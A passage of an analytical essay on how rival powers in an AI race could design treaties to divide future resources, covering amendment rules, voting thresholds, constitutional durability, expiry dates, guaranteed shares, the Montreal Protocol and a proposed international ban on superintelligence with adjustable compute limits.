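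The two kinds of manipulation also leave different evidence. B can show that A broke the agreement if inspectors find 3,000 undeclared units, but after losing two majority votes it has only minutes showing that the council followed its rules. That could make it harder for B to persuade other countries to intervene. Presidents' attempts to get around term limits offer some support for this. Openly amending the constitution failed in 15 of 40 attempts, whereas restarting the count of terms, going to court and delaying elections failed in only 1 of 14. But 14 cases is a small sample, and presidents presumably chose the methods they expected to work.

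Rules against particular tricks can make a council safer. If the status quo always enters the last vote and each member has a fixed percentage of the votes, A cannot get 99% by choosing the order of the votes or gain influence by selling shares to companies. A could still offer B 3,001 units to help it take C's share, because a bare majority can always divide the units among its members. Requiring unanimity would prevent that but would also give a selfish winner a veto.

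## Who may amend the agreement

A veto lets a selfish winner block a council's decisions, but a veto over changes to the agreement itself can protect the loser. If both powers must sign any change to an even split, the split is worth 5,000 units to each before the race, compared with 100 if the winner can cancel it alone. A treaty might instead let any two of three members amend it. If each power thinks a winner would have a 25% chance of persuading the third member to cancel the split, that treaty is worth about 1,880 units to each.

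The three treaties set the shares in identical clauses but have different amendment rules, which are procedural. Every substantive commitment therefore depends on a procedural one, even if the text does not mention amendment. For example, Anthropic could rewrite its pledge to pause because it needed nobody else's consent.

A weak amendment rule can also undo a demanding voting rule. Until 2000, a school bond in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. That year, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55%. It passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a school bond under either rule.

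### When members would vote to change their own rules

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) models a constitution as a pair of thresholds. The first is the number of votes needed to pass an ordinary proposal, and the second is the number needed to change the first. A constitution is self-stable if no alternative to the first threshold has enough supporters to meet the second. In the simplest constitutions, the two thresholds are the same.

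Members judge a threshold before they know which proposals will come up. Each member knows only the probability that it will prefer change to the status quo. It gains 1 if a vote produces the outcome it prefers and 0 otherwise.

In one of their examples, a group has ten members. Six reformers favour change 99% of the time, and four cautious members favour it 1% of the time. If exactly three members support a proposal, they are almost certainly all reformers, so each reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being a supporter and would rather the proposal failed. If exactly four support it, each reformer has nearly a two-thirds chance of being a supporter and would like it to pass. The reformers' ideal threshold is therefore four votes. By the same reasoning, the cautious members prefer eight.

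Suppose this group uses a simple majority of six for everything, including changes to its rules. The six reformers have enough votes to lower the threshold to four. But at four, the cautious members have enough votes to raise it to eight. It would then stay at eight, because the reformers don't have the eight votes needed to lower it. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

Some groups have no self-stable threshold if they use one number for both purposes. In another example, Barberà and Jackson consider five members. Three have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, the fourth 3/8 and the fifth 3/16. The ideal threshold is two votes for each of the first three members, three for the fourth and four for the fifth.

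| Votes needed for everything | Members who would change the rule | Their preferred change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | Raise it |
| 2 | Fourth and fifth | Raise it to 3 |
| 3 | First three | Lower it to 2 |
| 4 | First four | Lower it to 3 |
| 5 | All five | Lower it |

This group could switch between requiring two votes and three indefinitely. A separate threshold for amendments would prevent this. If ordinary proposals need three votes and changes to that rule need four, the rule stays in place, because only three members want a lower threshold and only one wants a higher one. Requiring seven votes for amendments would also preserve majority rule in the group of ten. Barberà and Jackson call constitutions that use the same threshold for ordinary decisions and amendments "dangerously simplistic".

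A two-thirds rule for amendments does not always protect simple majority voting. In a group of 16, 11 reformers make up just over two thirds, so they could lower the threshold for ordinary business below a majority. The only amendment rule that protects simple majority voting in every possible group is unanimity, or agreement by all but one member if the number of members is odd.

The model also shows that disagreement over rules comes from differences between members. If all members have the same chance of wanting change, even if it is only 1%, they all prefer a simple majority to a higher threshold, because each is more likely to be on the larger side of any vote. A and B are alike in this way before the race. Afterwards, the winner would want to change an even split and the loser would want to keep it, so they would no longer agree on how hard the agreement should be to amend.

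Barberà and Jackson assume equal votes, choices between two options and a fixed membership. A council that admitted copied digital minds would not have a fixed membership. They also do not ask whether a self-stable rule is a good one. Under unanimity, a very bad rule can survive as long as it suits one member.

### Why a bad rule can outlast its supporters

The reformers in the group of ten would make a mistake by lowering the threshold to four, since they would end up with eight. Barberà and Jackson's definition considers one change at a time, so it does not allow for members who look further ahead. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin allow for such members in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012).

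In one example, an absolute monarchy could become a constitutional monarchy, which could then become a democracy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy to absolutism. But once the middle class had power, it would introduce democracy, which the elite likes least, so an elite that cares enough about the future keeps the absolute monarchy.

*Dynamic Stability and Reform of Political Institutions* (Lagunoff 2005) reaches a similar result in a more general model. Those who hold power under one set of rules may refuse to adopt a second, even if they would like to be governed by it for a while, because those who gained power under the second set would then adopt a third.

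Suppose A and B each hold 5,000 units under an even split that they can change only by mutual agreement. They quarrel constantly over how to turn their shared mirrors, and a three-member council deciding by majority could end the quarrel and raise each power's holding to 5,500 units. But the council could also amend the split by majority. Assuming the usual logarithmic utility, A should refuse the council if it sees more than about a 5.6% chance that the council will later cut its holding to 1,000 units. B faces the same calculation, so both may reject a reform that would benefit them.

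They could avoid this by giving the council authority over the mirrors while still requiring both signatures to change the shares. A separate amendment rule can therefore make small reforms easier as well as large ones harder. This would be more valuable during an intelligence explosion, when a second change might follow the first within months, leaving little time to benefit from the first.

Lagunoff's model also points to a risk in councils where control changes hands. In one example, land rotates among the citizens, and under majority rule the owner of the median holding decides policy. When one citizen becomes that owner, he makes himself dictator. If A and B took turns as a chair with the power to amend the treaty, the first chair would have the same reason to abolish the rotation.

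Lagunoff finds that rules change more readily when people outside government can do things the government cannot replace. He cites Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that European elites extended the vote in the 19th century because concessions on policy alone could not prevent an uprising. A winner of the AI race might face little such pressure, because AI systems could replace many of the people whose cooperation it used to need.

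### Whether an amendment clause can amend itself

A high amendment threshold protects the shares only if the threshold itself is hard to lower. Suppose changing the split requires the consent of both A and B, but any two of the three members can change the amendment clause. A and the third member could first vote to drop the requirement for B's consent, then vote to cancel the split. The amendment clause therefore needs to be at least as hard to change as the clauses it protects.

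The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that a clause could govern its own replacement. In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), he considered section 88 of Denmark's constitution, which requires two parliaments and a referendum to approve any amendment. If Danes used section 88 to adopt an easier procedure, the new clause would owe its authority to section 88. But section 88 allows amendments only by its own procedure, which the new clause contradicts. Ross thought no valid argument could have a conclusion that contradicts one of its premises.

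His solution was to suppose an unwritten norm behind the constitution. It requires people to obey the authority that section 88 establishes until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. No legal procedure could amend this norm.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had a simpler answer to an earlier version of the puzzle. The old clause applies until the change and the new one afterwards, so they never conflict. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the American philosopher Peter Suber thought the contradiction was real but did little harm, because a rule is law if officials and citizens accept it as law, even if no one can derive it logically from an earlier rule. Suber's answer is more useful for a treaty between rivals. If A changed the amendment clause by a doubtful procedure, the new clause's force would depend on whether B and other countries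 accepted it.

Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns proposing changes to the rules. Some of its starting rules are "immutable", but the players can make one of them mutable by a unanimous vote and then amend it like any other. The US Constitution may allow a similar two-step change. Under Article V, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but the article does not specify whether an ordinary amendment could first repeal that protection.

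#### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions try to close this route by forbidding certain amendments altogether. Norway's 1814 constitution, an early example, bars amendments that contradict its principles or alter its "spirit". *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) notes that the German Basic Law revived the idea, and that Fiji adopted it in 2013 and Tunisia in 2014. Fiji used it to protect the constitution's grants of immunity, so an unamendable clause can serve the people who write it as well as the people it governs.

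Such a clause can explicitly protect itself and still fail. Honduras's constitution banned presidents from serving again and made both the ban and the clause protecting it unamendable. In 2015, the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. Tunisia's constitution forbade any amendment that would add to presidential terms. President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and replaced the whole constitution in 2022, so he did not need an amendment.

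Unamendable terms can also preserve injustices. Norway's 1814 constitution barred Jews from entering the kingdom, and parliament removed the ban in 1851. If the founders had made that clause unamendable, as they did the constitution's spirit, later Norwegians would have had to break or replace the constitution to let Jews in.

If the treaty is between only A and B, calling the split unamendable would add little to requiring both signatures to change it. Under the law of treaties, the parties can end or change almost any treaty if they all agree, including one that claims to be permanent. But if they gave another state a right and intended it to be revocable only with that state's consent, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars them from revoking it without that consent. A fund for the rest of the world would be safer if A and B gave named countries such a right to it, though a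 dominant winner might ignore that right too.

### What is known about how long constitutions last

The broadest evidence on amendment rules comes from national constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. It estimates that half of all constitutions last no more than 18 years and that only 19% last 50. Average lifespans ranged from about 10 years in Africa to 32 in Western Europe. Wars, coups and other crises shortened constitutions' lives, but features the drafters could choose also affected how long they lasted.

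Flexibility had one of the largest effects on how long constitutions lasted. A constitution that was unusually easy to amend (one standard deviation above the average) had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was unusually hard to amend. Constitutions that let courts review legislation also lasted longer, perhaps because judges could adapt the text through interpretation.

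Inclusion means involving the public in writing or approving the constitution, and letting more people take part in politics afterwards. People who know and value a constitution are more likely to defend it together when a leader breaks it. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions ratified by the public or by an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum may show little about what people want.

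The third factor is detail. Longer constitutions lasted slightly longer, although Elkins and colleagues had expected the opposite because specific commitments are more likely to obstruct a leader. Ginsburg and Melton suggest three reasons: the drafters must have trusted each other enough to agree on the details, clear terms help in a crisis, and promises to powerful groups give those groups a stake in keeping the constitution.

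The last reason is an argument for substantive commitments, because a group that has been promised something specific may defend the whole agreement, including the procedures, to protect what it was promised. But word counts also include procedural detail. Norway's constitution devoted 19 of its 110 original articles to royal succession and regency, where vague rules could have led to a contest for the throne. The finding is therefore better evidence for writing things down than for fixing outcomes. Versteeg and Zackin describe detailed, frequently amended constitutions as an alternative to entrenching broad principles, and find them in American states as well as in nations.

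#### Surviving by giving way

Norway shows how flexibility can work. A parliament elected after an amendment is proposed can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. By 2014, Norwegians had made 316 amendments in 67 years of the constitution's life. They had extended the vote from property holders and civil servants to all adults and turned a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system. Only the US Constitution is older than Norway's, and it is exceptional. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 although she smoked and ate large amounts of chocolate, because it has little of the flexibility, inclusion or detail that long-lived constitutions usually have.

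However, a constitution can survive while its limits on power disappear. In the 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues argue that flexibility helps constitutions survive partly because an ambitious leader who wants to escape a limit has less reason to discard the constitution when it is easy to amend. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have kept Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, and he declared it void in 1937. Decades later, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that let them run again. In the data, the first case counts as a constitution's death and the others as survivals, but the limit on the president failed in all of them.

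B would have no reason to value an AI treaty that lasted a century if A had amended B's share down to nothing in the first year. The 70% figure is evidence about keeping a document in force, which matters most to parties that want to go on making decisions together. It is much weaker evidence that a promised share should be easy to change.

The measure of flexibility also has problems. Elkins and colleagues estimated how much each type of procedure affected the rate of amendment and used the estimates to predict how long constitutions would last. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that a country's amendment culture, meaning its shared attitudes to changing the constitution, predicted change better than the amendment rule did. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. But countries often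 keep the same amendment rule when they adopt a new constitution, so this measure may partly reflect the rule. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, also note that measures of amendment difficulty often don't match actual amendment rates.

Elkins and colleagues also filled gaps in the historical data with averages, which makes results look more certain than they are. They advise caution about marginal results, including the finding on ratification in democracies. None of the constitutions governed two rival powers with separate armies, either. A government that replaces its constitution usually still has to live with its citizens, while a power that abandons a treaty may hope it won't have to live with its rival.

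### Agreements that expire

Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years. He had estimated from European life expectancies that most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then, and he did not think they should bind their successors. Ginsburg and Melton report that constitutions since 1789 have also lasted 19 years on average.

An expiry date limits how long a bad bargain can do harm and makes signing less risky for governments that do not know what the units will be worth. How much the parties lose by including one depends on how much they divide before the agreement ends. Suppose A and B split the resources that become available until the treaty expires, and the stronger power then takes everything else but leaves the other with what it already has. If each is equally likely to be the stronger power, each would value the treaty as follows.

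| Share of the 10,000 units divided before expiry | Stronger power's total | Weaker power's total | Value to each beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,950 | 50 | 705 |
| 10% | 9,500 | 500 | 2,179 |
| 50% | 7,500 | 2,500 | 4,330 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Even a treaty that covers only the first tenth of the units is worth more than 20 times as much as the race, because the first few hundred units matter most to the loser. But the resources of space might arrive late, and a 20-year treaty could expire before there was much to divide. It would be safer for the treaty to end after the parties had divided a set quantity. Even that would offer little protection if the stronger power might also seize what its rival already held.

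Expiry does not help every party to a bad bargain. If B accepted 3 units because it had only a 10% chance of winning the race, it could ask for more when the treaty ended. But A would have no reason to agree unless B had become stronger in the meantime.

New terms follow the new balance of power, so both powers also have a reason to race before the deadline. In the treaty that covers half of the units, raising A's chance of being the stronger power at expiry from 50% to 60% would be worth about 500 units to A. B has the same incentive. If both spend 400 units trying, the odds stay even and both are worse off.

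A weakness of the Washington Naval Treaty was that any party could end it after 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its designers had already begun work that year on the Yamato class, which became the heaviest battleships ever built. Bolivia tried the opposite approach in 1828 with a constitution that banned any amendment for ten years, but replaced it after three.

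Much depends on what happens by default when the date arrives. The stronger power can veto renewal if the treaty lapses unless both powers renew it. If the treaty instead continues until both agree to end it, the weaker power can keep it in force, and the date is only an occasion to negotiate. Intelsat's interim terms also continued until the members agreed on new ones, but that default helped the leader because the interim terms were in its favour.

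A third option is to let a wider group decide. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required a conference 25 years later, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Most of the parties had no nuclear weapons, so the five nuclear powers needed their support to keep the treaty. In 1995, the conference extended it indefinitely, alongside new commitments on disarmament and regular reviews. The states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make another extension depend on whether the nuclear powers had kept those commitments.

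## Arrangements that combine fixed limits with a decision procedure

Mixed arrangements fix limits on outcomes and leave everything inside those limits to a decision procedure. For example, A and B could guarantee each other 2,000 of the 10,000 units and let a council divide the remaining 6,000. Similarly, the majority that extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 could decide how long the treaty would last, but it could not lift the ban on spreading nuclear weapons.

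Deciding how tight to make the limits is difficult because tight limits may prevent a sensible response to a surprise, while loose ones give the loser little protection. Economists have worked out the best limits for some simpler problems.

### When a simple limit is enough

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a saver who expects to learn next year how urgently they need money, but also expects to be tempted to spend more than they now think wise. Leaving the choice open lets the saver act on what they learn, while restricting it limits overspending. Only the saver will know how urgent the need is, so a contract can't specify how much to spend in each case. The saver can only remove some of their own options in advance.

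In the model, the saver divides a fixed sum between spending c now and saving k for later. A higher need, θ, makes spending more valuable. Beforehand, the saver wants to maximise the expected value of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the value of spending and saving. When the time comes, they will instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend.

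Amador and colleagues prove two main results:

- If need has an upper bound, the best commitment always includes a minimum level of saving, which binds when need is greatest.
- This minimum is enough by itself if, and only if, greater needs do not become rarer too quickly. Below the point where the minimum binds, a 1% increase in need may reduce its probability density by at most (2 − β)/(1 − β)%, which is 6% when β is 0.8.

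The first result follows from how temptation distorts choices. A tempted saver with need θ spends as much as an untempted one with need θ/β. If the greatest possible need is 1.5 and β is 0.8, anyone with a need above 1.2 will want to spend more than even a need of 1.5 justifies. Giving these savers a choice has no benefit, so they should all face the same limit. The best limit is slightly stricter, because near that point restraint is still worth more than flexibility.

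The same mathematics applies to a government that learns how urgent public spending is but values it more than its citizens do, in which case the limit is a spending cap. It can also apply to A and B. Suppose A manages a joint stock of 100 units, which it can spend on its own security or leave in a shared reserve. Only A will know the need for security, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Both uses have logarithmic value. The treaty's drafters would want A to spend 50 units if the need is average and 60 if it is at its highest, but A values security more than they do.

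| How much more A values security | Best cap on A's spending | How often the cap binds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55.6 units | 50% of cases |
| 67% | 51.7 units | 86% of cases |
| 100% | 50 units | All cases |

The cap tightens as the disagreement grows. In the last row, A always spends 50 units, so the cap works as a fixed outcome. A and B should therefore give a council the most freedom on questions where the winner will still want roughly what both powers want, such as how to respond to a new disease, and fix the division of resources much more tightly.

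When greater needs become rare too quickly, the drafters can do better by also removing some options in the middle of the range. This pushes A to one end of the gap, which helps if A's spending falls more often than it rises.

The requirement that need has an upper bound matters more for the AI transition. If extreme needs are common enough, it may be best to have no cap, because even a huge request might be genuine. Amador and colleagues find that for a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of extreme values, full flexibility is best if the exponent is below 5 when β is 0.8. A and B can set a cap with more confidence if they can say how bad the worst case might be.

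They could also attach an escape clause to the cap. *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, by Halac and Yared, considers a biased decision-maker whose information someone else can check at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule lets the decision-maker either choose freely below a limit or request a check and then do whatever the evidence justifies. Under such a rule, A could spend more than 55.6 units only after showing that it faced an emergency. The arrangement would be vulnerable because A would have good reason to influence the inspectors.

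### Using a voting threshold as a commitment

A cap requires the parties to choose a number in advance. *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility* (Dal Bó, 2006) describes a voting rule that has a similar effect. Its main example is monetary policy. A central bank does best if people believe it will keep inflation low, but once they have set prices and wages, it may be tempted to stimulate the economy. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. However, such a banker may make poor decisions on questions that don't involve this temptation.

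Dal Bó's alternative is a large committee of randomly appointed members who vote after seeing what has happened to the economy. A high voting threshold favours the status quo, which can make the committee behave like Rogoff's cautious banker. The committee can use a simple majority on questions that don't involve the temptation.

Dal Bó proves that some supermajority rule produces the same policy as the cautious official whom the median citizen would have chosen. The proof assumes a "single-crossing" condition, which means roughly that members can be ranked from most to least willing to act. Under a second condition of this kind, people who chose the voting threshold by simple majority would pick that supermajority. An earlier version, *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), offers this as an explanation of why constitutional reform usually requires a supermajority.

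Suppose 100 members decide whether to draw on an emergency reserve. They rate emergencies from 1 to 100, and each member has a different minimum score for voting to act, so an emergency with a score of 70 receives 70 votes. A simple majority would act at 51. If the median member knows that they will be too eager in the moment and would rather wait for a score of 70, requiring 70 votes solves the problem.

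If the members were more alike, with two at each score from 26 to 75, the same emergency would receive 90 votes and the threshold would have to be 90. Dal Bó finds that the best supermajority is higher when members' preferences are more similar and when the temptation is stronger. It is lower when the economy is more volatile, because flexibility is more valuable then.

A council of A and B would not be a random sample of any population. With only two members, any voting threshold above one half gives each of them a veto. A and B could instead appoint a large panel of citizens from their own and other countries, but each power would then try to influence it.

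*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2000) shows that an outsider can sometimes manipulate a committee at little or no cost. Suppose six of nine members must approve a proposal. The outsider promises each member a large reward for voting yes if their vote decides the result, and a token reward if it does not. Members who care only about the outcome and the rewards may then all vote yes. In that case no single vote is decisive, so the outsider pays only the token rewards. Requiring seven or eight votes would not stop this. Requiring unanimity would make it expensive, because every vote would be decisive, and a secret ballot would make it harder for the outsider to know whom to reward.

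Other economists have varied the required majority with the decision. Grüner (2017), in *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits*, proposes a two-stage vote in which a government can run a deficit only if parliament approves it by a supermajority. In Gersbach and Pachl's *Flexible Majority Rules for Central Banks*, the required majority rises with the size of the change in interest rates, and a small change can pass with less than half the votes.

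A and B could let a simple majority of a larger council move 1% of the units but require four fifths of the votes to move 10%. A leader might then propose ten small changes instead of one large one. Gersbach and Pachl measure the change over a set period, which would block this tactic until the next period began.

### What a 20% guarantee is worth

In the earlier bargaining example, a leader with a 90% chance of winning took about 8,847 of the 10,000 units, which made the arrangement worth about 3,190 units to each power beforehand. Suppose the treaty forbids any deal that gives either power less than 20% of the units. The leader must then accept 8,000 units, and the other power receives 2,000.

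Before the news, each power has an even chance of being in either position. The logarithmic utilities of 8,000 and 2,000 units are about 3.90 and 3.30, which average to 3.60, the utility of 4,000 units. The same calculation gives the value of other guarantees.

| Share guaranteed to each power | Leader's units | Other power's units | Value to each beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,847 | 1,153 | 3,190 |
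| 10% | 8,847 | 1,153 | 3,190 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 30% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,580 |
| 40% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,900 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Guaranteeing each power 10% changes nothing, because the weaker power could bargain for more than that anyway. Above 20%, each increase helps less than the one before. If the treaty guaranteed each power 40%, it would leave 2,000 units to negotiate over and still be worth 98% as much as an even split.

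These figures assume that the guarantee limits only the deals the powers may sign, and that the powers go back to racing for everything if talks fail. A leader with more than about a 97.6% chance of winning would rather race than accept 8,000 units, so the guarantee would prevent a deal when the weaker power most needed one.

The guarantee is more useful if it also holds when talks fail. The powers would then be racing for only 6,000 units, and the loser would keep 2,000. The leader can therefore threaten the weaker power with less, so at odds of 90% the leader gets about 7,340 units and the other power about 2,660. Beforehand, this raises the value to each power from 4,000 units to about 4,420. However, it needs much stronger enforcement, because it binds a winner that has signed no further deal.

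### How much surprise would justify leaving the split open

A fixed split looks best in the table because the table leaves out surprises. Suppose there is a probability q of a surprise that reduces the fixed split to a fraction v of its value, for instance because most of the listed units prove unusable. Suppose also that powers that had left the division open could adapt fully.

The utility of the fixed split is log10(5,000) without the surprise and log10(5,000v) with it. Its expected utility is therefore log10(5,000) + q × log10(v), where log10(v) is negative. Bargaining alone is worth log10(3,190) in both cases, which is 0.195 less than log10(5,000). It becomes the better choice when the expected loss from the surprise exceeds that difference:

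q > 0.195 / −log10(v)

If the surprise destroys 90% of the split's value, then v = 0.1 and −log10(v) = 1, so bargaining alone is better when q is above about 19%.

The 20% guarantee can do better than either bargaining alone or the fixed split if the council can lift it when a surprise makes it harmful. This arrangement is worth 4,000 units without a surprise and 3,190 with one. It is always worth more than bargaining alone, and it overtakes the fixed split at a lower probability of surprise than bargaining alone does.

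| Value the fixed split keeps after a surprise | Chance of surprise above which bargaining alone beats the fixed split | Chance of surprise above which a 20% guarantee beats the fixed split |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 65% | 48% |
| One tenth | 19% | 11% |
| One hundredth | 10% | 5% |
| One thousandth | 6% | 3% |

A surprise that would halve the value of the split must be very likely to justify leaving everything open, while a disastrous one can justify it at much lower odds. Nobody can estimate the odds of unknown events precisely, but the formula shows how pessimistic someone must be about fixed terms to prefer having none.

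It also overstates the case for bargaining, because it assumes that talks always succeed. If talks had a 5% chance of failing and the race then continued, the 19% in the table would rise to 27%.

One weakness of the guarantee is that somebody must decide whether a surprise has occurred. Lifting the guarantee would give the leader an extra 847 units, so the leader would be tempted to call almost any news a surprise. If the leader always succeeded, the guarantee would add nothing. Requiring the weaker power's consent would prevent this, but that power might then refuse to lift a guarantee that had become harmful to both. An outside panel could decide instead, if the two powers could find one that neither controlled.

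### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have used a mixed arrangement to deal with scientific uncertainty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 listed chemicals that damage the ozone layer and set a timetable for reducing them. It also lets the parties adjust the timetable by a two-thirds majority if they try and fail to reach consensus.

Originally, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' combined consumption of the chemicals. Under an amendment agreed in 1990, it must instead include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting, so neither group can impose a change on the other. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including those that opposed it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

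The parties soon used this power. The first timetable required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990, the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They have made their adjustments by consensus so, as with Intelsat, it is unclear how much the voting rule mattered. Governments that knew they could lose a vote may have been more willing to compromise.

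The Protocol had several advantages that a council dividing the 10,000 units would lack. All countries benefit from an intact ozone layer, whereas every unit B gains from the council is one that A loses. Manufacturers also found substitutes faster than many had expected, and restrictions on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join and stay. The Protocol is therefore better evidence for adjustable safety rules than for adjustable shares.

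Some countries used exemptions to soften the limits. Industrialised countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005, but the parties could exempt uses they considered critical. The American exemption for that year exceeded a third of the country's 1991 consumption.

Others broke the rules secretly. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The stations could detect the gas because it escapes into the air. A secret training run might not leave a similar trace that other countries can measure from outside.

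### A ban on superintelligence with adjustable thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, applies a similar structure to AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, and proposes a halt that might last for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

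The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect the council to add other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. The coalition could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect, and they want these changes to require few parties so that the coalition can respond quickly.

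Speed would matter because better algorithms weaken fixed compute thresholds over time, including those in existing laws. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could legally train an equally capable model after about 15 months. The research restrictions should slow this progress, but compliance with them is much harder to verify than the location of chips.

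Suppose the United States and China each have a veto over the threshold. If they disagree, it stays at 10^24, which favours whichever country wants AI to advance. The drafters could reverse this by making the threshold fall by two thirds each year unless both countries voted to keep it. If efficiency tripled every year, the limit on capability would then stay roughly constant without any vote.

Other members would have little protection if the two countries agreed, because the two could raise the threshold as soon as both wanted to resume. OpenAI and Microsoft similarly dropped their AGI clause when neither wanted it.

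A government that wanted to cheat alone would have to hide chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that. At this speed, a single permitted cluster of 16 would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. But 100 clusters could reach 10^24 in two weeks if the government could link them efficiently. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $50 million, which is little for a state. Scher and colleagues therefore propose combining inspections with records of chip sales, power consumption data, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers.

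They acknowledge that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and risk exposing sensitive information during inspections. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Caps and voiding rules for early deals

The Executive Council could correct a mistaken threshold later, and Moorhouse's safeguards for early deals would limit the damage from a mistake that nobody corrects. In the Forethought paper, he suggests letting people commit in advance no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim to future resources. Alternatively, society could cap how much anyone may own.

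Moorhouse intends the 10% figure for individuals, but the two-power case gives a rough idea of the effect of such a cap. If the winner could promise only 10% of its 10,000 units, it would keep 9,000 and the loser would have 1,001. Beforehand, each power would value that deal at about 3,000 units, which is less than the 5,000 from an even split but 30 times the value of the race.

The cap would also protect a power that misjudged its own interests. In the earlier example, such a power gave up a gamble with an expected value of 1,000 units in return for 3. Under the cap, it could give up no more than about 100.

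A party could get around a cap by splitting one large commitment into several deals or by making deals through other companies, so the limit would have to apply to all of the party's commitments together. Someone would also have to estimate the party's eventual claim, which might be unknown when it signed.

Voiding rules protect people by releasing them from some deals they have already made. Courts can already void contracts on grounds such as duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not for poor judgement alone. Moorhouse would allow broader grounds for deals about future resources. The parties could also agree in advance to cancel a deal if a particular future AI model concluded that it was badly conceived, given what they could have known at the time. He thinks governments could make such clauses compulsory for some deals.

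The winner of a fair deal would have an obvious reason to call its bad bargain a mistake. Moorhouse recognises that an adjudicator would need to tell real errors of judgement from ordinary regret. If the adjudicator were an AI model, A might try to influence the model's training or choose the evidence it saw.

The harm from a wrong ruling depends on what replaces the deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that whichever of A and B wins will persuade the adjudicator to wrongly void an even split. If the winner then keeps everything, the split is worth about 3,380 units to each of them beforehand. If voiding instead leads to a division of 8,000 and 2,000, the split is worth about 4,890. A and B could therefore accept quite broad grounds for voiding if the loser were still guaranteed a minimum share.

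### Capability limits that rise with safeguards

In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related proposal that AI developers jointly limit scaling when safety work falls behind. He thought methods for aligning and monitoring AI were still too weak for laboratories to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

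Mink notes that the plan still needs specifics. One way to supply them would be a series of capability limits. Laboratories would agree on each limit and could exceed it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

Unlike Anthropic's original policy, these limits would apply to rivals too, so a careful company would not have to pause alone and fall behind. If the companies could not agree that the safeguards were adequate, the existing limit would presumably stay in place, which favours caution provided that they cannot simply leave the agreement.

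Such limits would need a measure of capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, and unlike a count of training operations, it reflects improvements in algorithms.

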